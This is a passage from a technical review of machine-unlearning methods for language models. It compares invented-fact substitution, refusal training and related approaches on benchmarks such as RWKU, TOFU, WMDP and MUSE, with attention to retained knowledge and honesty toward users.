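Their main experiment compares substitution with the other methods on RWKU, a benchmark whose forget targets are 200 famous people. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with direct and fill-in-the-blank questions and, for the forget set only, adversarial prompts designed to elicit the original facts. AltPO on Llama, for example, lost 0.394 on the retain set and 0.643 on the forget set, which gives a retain cost of 0.61. In the table, "plain counterfactual tuning" means ordinary training on passages with invented facts.

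| | Llama, forget | Llama, retain | Llama, retain cost | Mistral, forget | Mistral, retain | Mistral, retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.923 | 0.921 | | 0.799 | 0.825 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.50 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.281 | 0.455 | 0.71 |
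| Preference training toward invented passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.91 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.651 | 0.590 | 1.60 |

Plain counterfactual tuning had a retain cost above 1, meaning it destroyed more of the knowledge it was meant to keep than of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

The ratio is an imperfect comparison because the methods stopped at different levels of forgetting, and the last stretch of forgetting may do the most damage. But a few rows have similar levels of forgetting, and in those rows substitution still did more damage. On Mistral, gradient ascent and AltPO brought forget accuracy to 0.263 and 0.281, but gradient ascent kept 0.584 of retained accuracy while AltPO kept 0.455. On Llama, NPO and preference training toward invented passages forgot about equally, but NPO kept 0.731 and the other method kept 0.410.

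One possible reason AltPO did no measurable harm on TOFU is that researchers had added the benchmark's fictitious authors to the model shortly before removing them. By contrast, the model learned about the people in RWKU during its main training, from text that connects them with many other things. The retain loss may also matter. Mekala and colleagues had noticed that RWKU's own version of preference training made models invent facts about people outside the forget set, and they relied on the retain loss to limit this. Ye and colleagues don't state whether their AltPO runs included that loss, so they may have tested a weaker version of the method.

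Knowledge conflict can't explain the whole pattern either. AltPO trains on contradictory answers by design, yet on both models it harmed retained knowledge less than half as much as plain counterfactual tuning did. AltPO also makes the true answer less likely, which probably achieves forgetting that would otherwise take more training on false text.

### Invented answers on other subjects

Ye and colleagues used HaluEval to measure how much hallucination spread to unrelated subjects. HaluEval is a large set of user questions with ChatGPT replies that people have labeled as accurate or hallucinated. Their scores are the rate at which each model avoided hallucination, so higher is better.

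| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| Preference training toward invented passages | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.706 |

The improvement after refusal training on Llama is probably not real. The model had begun to refuse harmless questions too, and a refusal contains no invented facts.

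The paper also reports a hallucination cost, which is the fall in this rate divided by the fall in forget accuracy. Some of the reported costs don't match the reported falls, so the rates are a safer guide. For plain counterfactual tuning on Llama, for example, the paper gives 1.235, but 0.326 divided by 0.299 is 1.09.

Ye and colleagues count any rise in wrong answers on unrelated subjects as spillover, so their definition doesn't distinguish a habit of inventing from general damage, which also makes a model give more wrong answers. The Mistral results help separate the two. Gradient ascent, refusal training and plain counterfactual tuning all lowered that model's retained accuracy by about the same amount, between 0.235 and 0.250. The rate on HaluEval fell by 0.047 for gradient ascent, 0.055 for refusal training and 0.113 for counterfactual tuning. So about half of the fall under counterfactual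 tuning looks like the general damage that the other methods cause, and the rest may come from training on false facts. This is a rough estimate from one model, but it supports the idea that spillover is a separate problem.

MEOW's limitations section also lists increased hallucination as a risk. This is harder for a developer to contain than excessive refusals, because users notice refusals but may not notice a false answer on an unrelated subject.

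### A pipeline that avoids contradictions

Ye and colleagues then tested whether consistent inventions would do better. Their pipeline has three stages.

1. A program extracts the checkable facts from a person's biography, such as date of birth, birthplace, education and family, and puts them in a list.
2. A language model replaces all the values together, under instructions to keep them compatible. If the new birthplace is Beijing, the country has to be China.
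3. A language model writes 500 varied passages from the new list. A text search checks each passage against the list, and the pipeline discards and rewrites any that fail.

Each passage now needs checking against one short list instead of 499 other passages. The text search can confirm that a passage gives Lima as the birthplace, but it may miss a later remark about childhood winters by the fjord.

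As intended, almost no pairs of gradients opposed each other any longer, and their average similarity rose to 0.694, where 1 means the same direction. Consistency may not be the only reason, though. The new passages all draw on the same few facts, so they repeat each other more, and repetition alone would make gradients similar.

To measure the effect on the model, the researchers mixed consistent and separately invented passages in different proportions and trained Llama-3-8B on each mixture. TriviaQA is a test of general-knowledge questions. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies, assuming the same starting values as in the main experiment.

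| Share of consistent passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | TriviaQA | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

Forgetting improved only when all the passages were consistent, and retained accuracy hardly changed. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the result. That holds for forgetting, but retained accuracy was highest when 90 percent of the passages were consistent, and the retain cost there was already close to its lowest value.

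The gain is also modest. A retain cost of 0.65 is still more than twice that of gradient ascent and slightly above AltPO's, and the TriviaQA score fell. The first row uses the same kind of passages as plain counterfactual tuning in the main experiment, but its retain cost is 0.80 rather than 1.30. Some other difference between the experiments, most likely the training settings, had a larger effect than removing the contradictions. A developer with high retain costs should therefore try a different learning rate or a shorter run before writing a consistent biography.

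There are no HaluEval results for the consistent passages. Consistency removes contradictions among the false facts, but the model still trains on false facts, so there is little reason to expect consistency to stop the spillover.

The training itself is reasonably fast. On one type of graphics card, plain counterfactual tuning took about 10 minutes per person and AltPO took 11, compared with 8 for gradient ascent and 2 for refusal training. The extra work is in writing and checking the passages, which gradient ascent and refusal training don't need.

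### Borrowing another person's life

Another way to get a consistent biography is to use a real person's. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, redirect the model's internal representation of one person to that of another. In their example, the model answers questions about Stephen King with what it learned about Donald Trump, whose birthplace, schooling and family are already consistent with one another.

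The method, called ROCR, involves no training. The researchers feed the model five sentences that contain King's name and record the average internal activity at the end of the name. They do the same for Trump, then calculate a small change to one weight matrix that shifts the activity for King toward the activity for Trump. A constraint keeps the matrix's output nearly the same for activity recorded from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. Once those recordings exist, each redirection takes seconds.

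On Llama-3-8B and the same 200 public figures, the average probability of the correct answer to a direct question fell from 46 to 13 percent, while on the retain set it fell from 59 to 57 percent. The retain-set probability therefore fell by 0.06 points for each point of forgetting, far less than the 0.25 points for gradient ascent in the same test. These results use probabilities instead of accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the retain-set losses above.

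Other question formats were harder. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct answer fell only from 71 to 54 percent. Refusal training did worse, at 67 percent, because it had taught the model little beyond refusing direct questions. ROCR is also triggered by the name, so a question about "the author of *Carrie*" might not be redirected. And it attributes one real person's life to another, which creates a problem of honesty toward users that an invented biography partly avoids.

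### Why a science is harder to rewrite than a biography

A biography suits this kind of pipeline because it contains few facts and very little outside it depends on them. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, which a person can check by hand. Saying that Elin Sund was born in Lima, for example, doesn't require any change to the history of Norway.

A scientific fact has no such list. Suppose a developer wants a model to give a false boiling point for ethanol. The true value affects how distilleries separate alcohol from water, how quickly a spill evaporates and what happens to wine in a hot pan. A model that knows ethanol's vapor pressure at other temperatures can also work out the true boiling point. To keep the substitute consistent, the developer would have to falsify all of these facts too, but most of them belong in the retain set. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on attributes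 that fit a list, and that knowledge involving causal links or several steps of inference remains a major challenge.

Their results also cover only famous people and models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A larger model might more easily keep the invented facts separate from the rest of its knowledge, or it might be better at detecting that they don't fit. A private person appears in far fewer texts, so a developer would have less to contradict and might need only a few dozen passages instead of 500. Fiction falls somewhere between a biography and a science. The facts about Ida Voss come mostly from one book, but the plot links them by cause and effect. A list of attributes doesn't record that she could repair the lighthouse lamp only because she knew how to work glass.

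## Checking what users are told after the removal

A consistent substitute is still a false answer, and its effect depends on who reads it. Someone who has finished *Lanterns at Corve* knows that Ida Voss isn't a harbor pilot, so they may trust the model less but won't be misled. A student who hasn't read the book can't tell that the answer is false, and a carefully written substitute makes this worse by removing contradictions that might have made the student suspicious. The greatest risk is to people who act on the answer, such as a patient asking about a drug. Wrong technical instructions can injure whoever follows them, and false statements about a real person may also break the law.

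All of these people may type the same question, so the developer has to choose one reply for everyone.

### The case against invented answers

Gu and colleagues define honesty in a way that rules out substitution, among other behaviors. They consider a model honest about forgotten knowledge if it admits that it can't answer and keeps to this when someone rephrases the question. A model fails if it gives the forgotten answer, makes something up, or declines once and then answers. Substitution fails because it deliberately has the model make something up. Their objection that this misleads users is plausible, since a confident answer gives people no reason to look elsewhere, as "I don't know" would.

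Their exception for varied replies in creative tasks would cover a request for a new scene about Ida, where no single trade is correct, but not a question about the published novel.

The verdict on substitution follows from the definition, not an experiment. None of the nine methods that Gu and colleagues tested trains a model on invented facts, and they didn't measure what people believed after reading the replies. The definition also treats a generic guess such as "teacher" the same as a specific invention, although a model that never saw the novel might make the same guess.

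### Asking the same question twice

The tests use about 1,200 open questions from the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and have three steps.

1. The researchers put each question to the model, with and without a reminder to decline if unsure. A program looks for phrases such as "I don't know". The share of questions that the model declines is the rejection rate.
2. For each declined question, they ask whether the model is really sure it doesn't know, and allow only "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" or another refusal counts as keeping to the refusal. The share of refusals that survive is called QAMRC, for Q&A multi-turn rejection consistency.
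3. They multiply the two numbers to get RR2R, the rejection rate after two rounds.

For example, a model trained with ReVa, the paper's own method, declined 60.86 percent of the 1,200 questions, or about 730. In the second round, it still declined 74.66 percent of those, or about 545. It therefore declined 45.4 percent of all the questions in both rounds (0.6086 × 0.7466).

The phrase search is fairly reliable. When the researchers compared it with a language model judge on 4,000 replies, 88 percent of the replies the search flagged were refusals, and it found 91 percent of all refusals. The follow-up question is a weaker test. A model that answers "Yes" to everything would get a perfect score, and a model that answers "No" is counted as having abandoned its refusal even though it hasn't revealed anything.

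The researchers also gave models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as the fifth and last option. To check whether models chose this option for its meaning, they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. After NPO, one model chose "I don't know" on 71.0 percent of questions and the weather sentence on 71.1 percent. It had learned to prefer the last position, and when the researchers shuffled the options in a separate test, the two rates fell to 19 and 18 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

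Consistent answers don't show that a model is honest either. A model that has learned a counterfactual substitute well would answer that Ida is a harbor pilot every time someone asked. It would pass a test of whether its answers are stable and fail only a test of whether it responds that it doesn't know.

### What the models said

The table gives the main results for Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to better protect retained knowledge.

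| | Declined at first | Still declined after the follow-up | Chose "I don't know" in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 9.2% |

RMU brought multiple-choice accuracy close to random guessing, but the model almost never responded that it lacked the information. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. After unlearning with RMU, the model gave a made-up description of the drug, and after NPO, it repeated meaningless tokens.

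This weakens the case against substitution in one respect, because a method that only aims to erase can also leave users with invented answers. The developer can check a substitute before training on it, but she hasn't read the answers the model invents. Vioxx is also an odd thing to make a model forget, because someone who finds an old packet needs to know that the drug was withdrawn, and they won't learn that from an invented answer or a refusal.

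Gradient ascent methods damaged the models so badly that their honesty hardly matters. The original model answered 1,591 questions in a general-knowledge set correctly, and the NPO model answered 53.

Refusal training by itself mostly hid the knowledge. On a second model, it lowered multiple-choice accuracy only from 71.1 percent to 70.7 percent. That model declined only 15 percent of the open questions, and about a third of those refusals remained after the follow-up. Refusal training after RMU worked better at first, but more than half of the refusals then disappeared.

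ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, changes the target of RMU. The researchers ask an RMU-trained model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in a particular John Smith's brain, and average the model's internal activity just before each reply. Training then pushes the representations of forget-set text toward this average instead of RMU's random vector. ReVa takes about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for the refusal training. The model still answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly.

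The method works only after erasure. Without RMU, the model declined just 2.4 percent of questions and kept its original accuracy. Even with RMU, it rarely chose "I don't know" in multiple-choice questions (the published tables disagree on whether the rate was 3 or 7 percent). In a separate test with rephrased follow-ups, the rejection rate fell from 64 percent in the first round to 25 percent in the fifth. Little of the original knowledge seems to remain, so many of the later replies are probably made up, and a persistent user may end up no better informed than with a substitute.

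### What refusals cost

A model that learns to decline one question may also decline related ones. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse questions about public figures began to refuse harmless questions too. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for JensUn, a method that trains a model to reply "No idea". The forget set has 100 questions on five lesser-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. On related questions that the model should still answer, 4.2 percent of 4,000 replies contained a refusal or broken text.

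That is about one reply in 24, which many developers would accept. But the rate may be higher on new questions. The 4,000 replies match the size of the retain training set, which had 400 questions in ten wordings each, so the model had probably been trained on many of these questions.

The size of the first training steps explains part of the damage that refusal training does. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the next word of the refusal. The ordinary loss, −log q, pushes on the model's scores with a total force of 2(1 − q). JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and its force is

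q × (1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q)

At the start of training, the model is very unlikely to say "No idea". If the probability q of that answer is 0.001, the gradient is about 2 for the ordinary loss and about 0.007 for JensUn's. Ordinary refusal training therefore makes its largest changes before the retain loss can limit them, because the retain loss has no effect until the model has changed.

JensUn lowered a 3-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on the forget set from 76 percent to zero, even though Singh and colleagues counted a fact as remembered if the model gave it in response to any of many wordings of the question. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 60 to 56 percent. With the more usual KL divergence, forgetting was almost as complete, but accuracy on the retain set fell to 51 percent and a language model judge rated the replies to ordinary requests clearly worse.

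A model that refuses may still be able to give the answer, which is a separate problem. When Singh and colleagues applied standard refusal training to ten public figures in RWKU, the model could still answer 75 percent of the forget questions in at least one wording, compared with 79 percent before. JensUn reduced this to only 6 percent, so training toward a refusal doesn't necessarily leave the knowledge accessible. After a longer run on the historical topics, further training on the retain set brought back only 3 percent of the forgotten answers. However, JensUn did considerable damage on the public figures, where retained accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61 to 42 percent.

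A refusal can also reveal that someone removed information. If a model describes Elin Sund's poems, schooling and travels but declines to give her birthplace, a reader may guess that she asked for its removal and may go looking for it. If the model gives the same "I don't know" for thousands of obscure people, the reply reveals very little. A special refusal message reveals more, because anyone can ask many questions and list the ones that trigger it. The more accurately a system separates questions about removed information from other questions, the more accurate that list becomes. A plausible substitute answer hides the removal as long as nobody compares it with another source.

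### Forgetting without inventing

Several researchers have tried to combine erasure with a sensible reply. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, work on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. They hide each token in turn, and if the model's prediction becomes much less certain, they treat that token as carrying a fact. They then multiply the attention to such tokens by 1 − λ and rescale all the attention weights to add up to one. If a fact-bearing token receives half of the attention and λ is 0.8, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, then rises to 0.17 after rescaling. A small added module with about 12 million parameters learns to reproduce this pattern on the forget set, and to give slightly more attention to important tokens on the retain set.

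After the model had unlearned five fictitious authors from TOFU, GPT-4 judged that none of its replies about them repeated the old facts or invented new ones. When the questions were reworded or distorted, 5 to 7 percent of the answers were invented. The model's accuracy on other authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76, and its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

A judge that looks for invented facts can miss replies that are false or unfinished in other ways, and the sample replies include both problems. The original model gave Brussels as the birthplace of the author Evelyn Desmet. A competing method produced London, while attention shifting produced "Nobody knows." That reply is also false, since her biography gives the birthplace. An accurate reply would be that the model can't answer. For another author, the reply broke off after "Jaime was born on". Tan and colleagues acknowledge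 that traces of the knowledge may remain inside the model, and that the method is less suitable for creative tasks.

Yang and colleagues let a program supply the refusal. Their method, Distinguishable Deletion, calculates an energy from the scores z that the model gives to every possible next token. With the usual temperature setting of 1, it is

energy = −log(sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

With three tokens and scores of 8, 1 and 1, the energy is −8.0. With scores of 1, 1 and 1, it is −2.1. The researchers interpret high energy as a sign that the model has no definite answer. This doesn't always hold, because scores of 8, 8 and 8 give −9.1 although the model has no preference among the tokens. Training therefore has to separate the forget set from the retain set by raising the energy on the first and lowering it on the second. When a reply's energy later exceeds a threshold, the program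 replaces the reply with a prepared refusal.

After an 8-billion-weight Llama model unlearned a tenth of the TOFU authors, the threshold caught every forgotten question, including those in attacks designed to get around it. The best competing detector caught 97 percent before the attacks and 96 percent after. The score for retained knowledge fell only from 7.46 to 7.43. Unlearning hazardous knowledge did more damage to other knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 26 percent, about the level of guessing, but accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects also fell, from 59 to 53 percent. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the program that swaps the replies, and then only the erasure protects the knowledge.

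*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents FASD, a method for models that take both images and text. The goal is "honest ignorance", meaning that the model should lose the knowledge and then say so. FASD lowers the probability of only the words that carry the answer, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". At the same time, the model learns to decline by imitating a frozen copy of itself that has been told the information is unavailable. The method blocks the forgotten name from the copy's predictions so that the model can't relearn it from them. Another term in the training objective preserves the answers to retained questions.

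The tests of the method used invented people with photographs and biographies. The table shows the effect of leaving out one part of the method at a time on a model with 8 billion weights. For the first column, the model had to choose one of four answers and couldn't decline, so guessing would get 25 percent right.

| | Correct when it can't decline | Quality of refusals, out of 5 | Retained questions wrongly declined |
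|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16% | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| Without lowering the true answer | 50% | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| Without learning to decline | 58% | 1.1 | 0% |
| Without the retain term | 8% | 5.0 | 100% |

The model in the second row refuses well but still has much of the knowledge. Similarly, a model steered toward refusing, with no change to what it knows, answered 46 percent of questions correctly once it couldn't decline. The model in the last row declines everything, so it scores perfectly on any test limited to the forget set.

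Hardly any knowledge disappeared without the second part of the method, although Chen and colleagues credit the first part with removing the knowledge and the second with teaching the refusal. The forgetting also transferred poorly to a separate test set that the benchmark uses to check it. There, the full method lowered multiple-choice accuracy only from 61 to 40 percent, and the overlap between open replies and the true answers only from 0.35 to 0.33. A developer who looked only at the original forget questions would greatly overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

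### Labels, vague answers and refusals

A developer who wants to use substitutes without deceiving anyone could train the model to label them as substitutes, or to give a true answer that leaves out the sensitive detail. The replies below are illustrations.

| | Ida Voss's trade | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled substitute | "She is a harbor pilot." | "It is a cough medicine." |
| Labeled substitute | "I can't give her trade in the novel. In an invented version, she could be a harbor pilot." | "I can't describe it. An invented description would be a cough medicine." |
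| Vague true answer | "She has a skilled trade in Corve." | "It is a painkiller that is no longer sold." |
| Plain refusal | "I don't know." | "I don't know. Please ask a pharmacist." |

A label makes the reply honest only while the two stay together. A student may copy the second sentence into an essay without the first, and a program that extracts short answers may keep only "harbor pilot". The model may also drop the label later in the conversation. The developer can test for this the way Gu and colleagues tested refusals, by asking again and counting how many replies still have the label. The label has to be in the training answers, since a notice on a website won't reach someone who uses the model through another company's product.

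When a user asks a factual question, such as a patient asking about Vioxx, an invented answer teaches them nothing even if it is labeled, and they might remember it as real. A labeled substitute makes more sense when the user wants something to work with, such as a character for a new story. Training on labeled inventions might also cause less hallucination on other topics than training on unlabeled false statements, but that would need testing.

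Vague true answers suit targets where only the detail is sensitive. The reply about Vioxx leaves out most of the information the model once had and still warns the patient. But the model must keep some of the knowledge to give a true answer, so this approach doesn't satisfy someone who wants all of it removed. Users can also recover the detail by asking further questions. If one true answer reveals that Ida's trade involves heat, and the next that she makes windows, the user can work out what her trade is.

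A refusal is the safest choice for people who might act on a wrong answer, especially if it points them to a better source. Its wording should reflect whether the training removed the knowledge. "I don't know" is accurate only if it did, so it is false when the model can still pick the right answer from a list. "I can't answer that" is accurate either way, but it hints that there is something to find.

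## Copyrighted fiction and other creative works

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) introduced generic substitution in *Who's Harry Potter?*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, to stop producing the contents of the Harry Potter books, aiming to replace each word of the books with a generic substitute.

"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" first considers gradient ascent and describes two problems with it. The first is that most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If Harry introduces himself and training lowers the probability of his name, the model may unlearn what usually follows "my name is". The second is that if the text says Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, making "Ron" less likely just moves the probability to "Hermione".

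### Predicting what a model without the books would say

Eldan and Russinovich had no model without the books to copy from, so they estimated its predictions in two ways. One uses a reinforced model, a copy of the original that they trained further on the books and on a million tokens of synthetic blog posts and discussions about them. This copy is so full of Harry Potter that it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt mentions the series. If a word scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original, it probably comes from the books, and the formula lowers its score:

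v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v lists a model's scores for every possible next token. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so only increases count. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose a developer applies the formula to the sentence "Ida Voss went back to her ..." in *Lanterns at Corve*.

| Next word | Original score | Reinforced score | Increase | Generic score |
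|---|---|---|---|---|
| furnace | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 − 5 × 2.0 = −4.0 |
| room | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| desk | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 2.0 |

The generic prediction is "room". Without ReLU, the score of "room" would rise to 6.5 just because the reinforced model favors it less.

The formula fails when the reinforced model predicts the plot better than the original model. If the original model predicts that Harry will look for Ron, and the reinforced model correctly predicts Hermione, the formula lowers only the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the most likely word. It also fails when the original model already gives one word nearly all the probability, because more training then barely changes the scores.

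"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" also used a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive expressions, which GPT-4 compiled from passages of the books, with an ordinary replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The researchers then replaced these terms in the books and recorded what the original model predicted after each word of the altered text. For example, the model might predict "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" but "art" after "Jon studies".

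The combined method used the predictions on the altered text as v_baseline in the formula and took the highest-scoring token at each position as the label. The model then trained on the original text with these labels as the correct next tokens. In one passage, the label for "Ron" was "her", and for "wands" in "They directed their wands" it was "gaze".

Keeping the original text as the context is important because, if the model had only learned to treat "Harry" as "Jon", a user could get around the unlearning by swapping the names in the prompt and back again in the reply. Training on the original context instead weakens the link between Harry Potter and magic. But it can also teach the model contradictions, such as a Harry who says "Hi, my name is Jon". To limit this, the researchers counted only the first appearance of each dictionary term in a block of 512 tokens and made its replacement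 less likely later in the block.

The final training took about 150 steps and one or two hours of graphics-card time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the original model.

### What Llama-2 forgot

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored the completions for familiarity with the books. A detail unique to the series counted five times as much as a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt hadn't mentioned. A second score used 30 prompts and added up the probability of next words that come from the books. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending to a short passage.

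| | Before | After 20 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 |

Most of the forgetting happened in the first 20 steps, and most of the damage to other abilities came later. Stopping that early would be risky, though, because some associations faded much more slowly than the average. After 20 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had hardly changed, at 22 percent, and it reached zero only at step 120. Other associations lasted even longer. In a sentence about the scar in the Defense Against the Dark Arts class, the probability of "forehead" was still 19 percent at the end.

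The researchers also found leaks in the model's replies. It listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it correctly filled in "Mudblood" in a sentence about the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. The researchers describe the leaked knowledge as the kind found on Wikipedia, and suspect it came from text about the films, merchandise and theme park, which the forget set didn't cover.

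Both parts of the method contributed to the result. The reinforced model alone had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The dictionary alone could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered benchmark scores more. The ARC-Challenge score fell to 0.40, and the score on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, fell to 0.61 instead of 0.66.

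Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to find what it still knew. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested it on Harry Potter trivia and found that it did about as well as the original model. This result seriously challenges the familiarity scores. Most of the prompts used for those scores were passages to continue, which is also what the model trained on, while trivia questions test the same facts in a different format. The method seems to have changed the model's continuations more than its knowledge of the story.

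### Why fiction suits the method, and where this stops

Fiction has three properties that make replacement easier. Its names are distinctive enough to find with a dictionary. Facts inside an invented world have few consequences outside it, so changing "Quidditch" to "Skyball" doesn't require changing facts about geography. A story also has many acceptable continuations. For example, the original model wrote that Ron and Hermione went to the Gryffindor common room, while the trained model wrote, just as acceptably, that they went to the park to play basketball.

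Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction and textbooks. Such works contain fewer unique terms and convey ideas and cultural perspectives that a list of replacements may not capture. For example, replacing every technical term in an economics textbook would leave its argument about prices intact. Eldan and Russinovich also note that GPT-4's training had already covered Harry Potter when they used it to generate the dictionary. Their early experiments suggested that GPT-4 could extract the terms from an unfamiliar book too, but a little-known novel is a harder case than the one they tested.

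The second property holds for facts inside the story but not for real-world facts about the book, such as who wrote it, when it appeared and who its characters are. Several of the trained model's answers got these facts wrong, and the substitutes made false claims about other people's work. The model described Snape as a character from the television show *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. It also said Hogwarts came from "Harry Hex", apparently an invented series, which it credited to the real novelist Sarah Pinborough.

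Some creative works also lack distinctive names. A love song may contain only ordinary words, leaving little for a replacement dictionary to cover. In a realistic novel, many of the names are real places and historical figures, and replacing them would teach the model false things about Paris or the French Revolution.

### Harry Potter and the news

A direct comparison of fiction and non-fiction would help to test these explanations, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran something close to one in *MUSE*. They fine-tuned one model on the Harry Potter books and pages from a fan wiki, and another on BBC news articles. They then tried to make the first model forget the books and the second forget some of the articles. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much a model's output overlaps with the true text or answer.

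| | Books, before | Books, after | Books, retrained | News, before | News, after | News, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the forgotten text | 99.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 | 58.4 | 19.7 | 20.8 |
| Questions about the forgotten text | 59.4 | 55.7 | 28.9 | 63.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Questions about the retained text | 66.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 | 55.2 | 28.3 | 55.0 |

On both subjects, the model nearly stopped reproducing the text. It could still answer almost as many questions about the books as before, but it could no longer answer most of the questions about the news that it had answered before. The news result was also unsuccessful, because the model did worse on the forgotten articles than one that had never read them, and its score on the retained articles fell by about half. The retain cost on these questions is 0.89 for the books and 0.63 for the news, whereas one would expect a lower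 cost for the books if fiction were easier to replace.

However, *MUSE* tested only part of the Harry Potter method, leaving out the dictionary and the training on new labels. Each time its version generated a word, it compared the original and reinforced models and lowered the probability of words that the reinforced model favored. Eldan and Russinovich had found this step ineffective on basic questions when they used it alone.

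The books result fits their explanation of why it fails. The model had memorized the books almost perfectly, so reinforcing it further would have changed its answers very little. Even a small change could break an exact continuation, because one different word changes the words that follow. The news model had memorized less, so it could have learned more from reinforcement. The two columns also come from different base models and different kinds of retained text, so they are weak evidence about whether the full method suits fiction better than news. The comparison with the senators by Shah and colleagues leaves the same question open.

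*MUSE* shows that a model can lose the text of a novel but keep facts about it. Lee and colleagues count the remaining knowledge as a failure because they assume an author may want the facts removed too. Keeping the facts may be better for a developer who only has to stop the model from copying the text.

### Removing the text and keeping the facts

Russinovich later pursued this narrower aim in *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), a method meant to stop a model from reciting a book while leaving it able to explain who Harry Potter is. It also uses a kind of generic substitution, but it replaces individual words in a passage instead of facts.

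The program selects one token after every five in the memorized text. At each selected position, it takes the model's ten most likely tokens, removes the correct one and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the passage reads "She lowered the pipe into the furnace", and the model gives "furnace" a probability of 0.8, "fire" 0.1, "water" 0.06 and "flames" 0.04. Without "furnace", the others become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training moves the model toward these values. At all other positions, training keeps the predictions as they were. Afterward, the model still assigns most of the probability to something hot, but it can no longer reproduce the sentence.

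The paper tests four models with 6 to 8 billion weights on excerpts from ten works, including several set largely in real places, such as *A Tale of Two Cities*, *Les Misérables* and the Sherlock Holmes stories. After training, the longest word sequence shared by the output and the original was two to five words on average. In a harder test with articles the models had memorized, this length fell from over 360 words to four or five. Changing only about one token in fifty reduced it to 68 words. The paper says that general test scores never fell by more than 1 percent, but its results include a drop of about two points for one model on WinoGrande.

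The real settings didn't cause any obvious trouble, probably because the method isn't meant to change the model's knowledge of London or Paris. But the general tests don't show whether the models could still discuss the ten works, an ability the method was also meant to preserve. Russinovich and Salem also acknowledge that someone could extract the content with a series of yes-or-no questions. That would matter if the aim were secrecy, but the method is supposed to leave plot summaries available.

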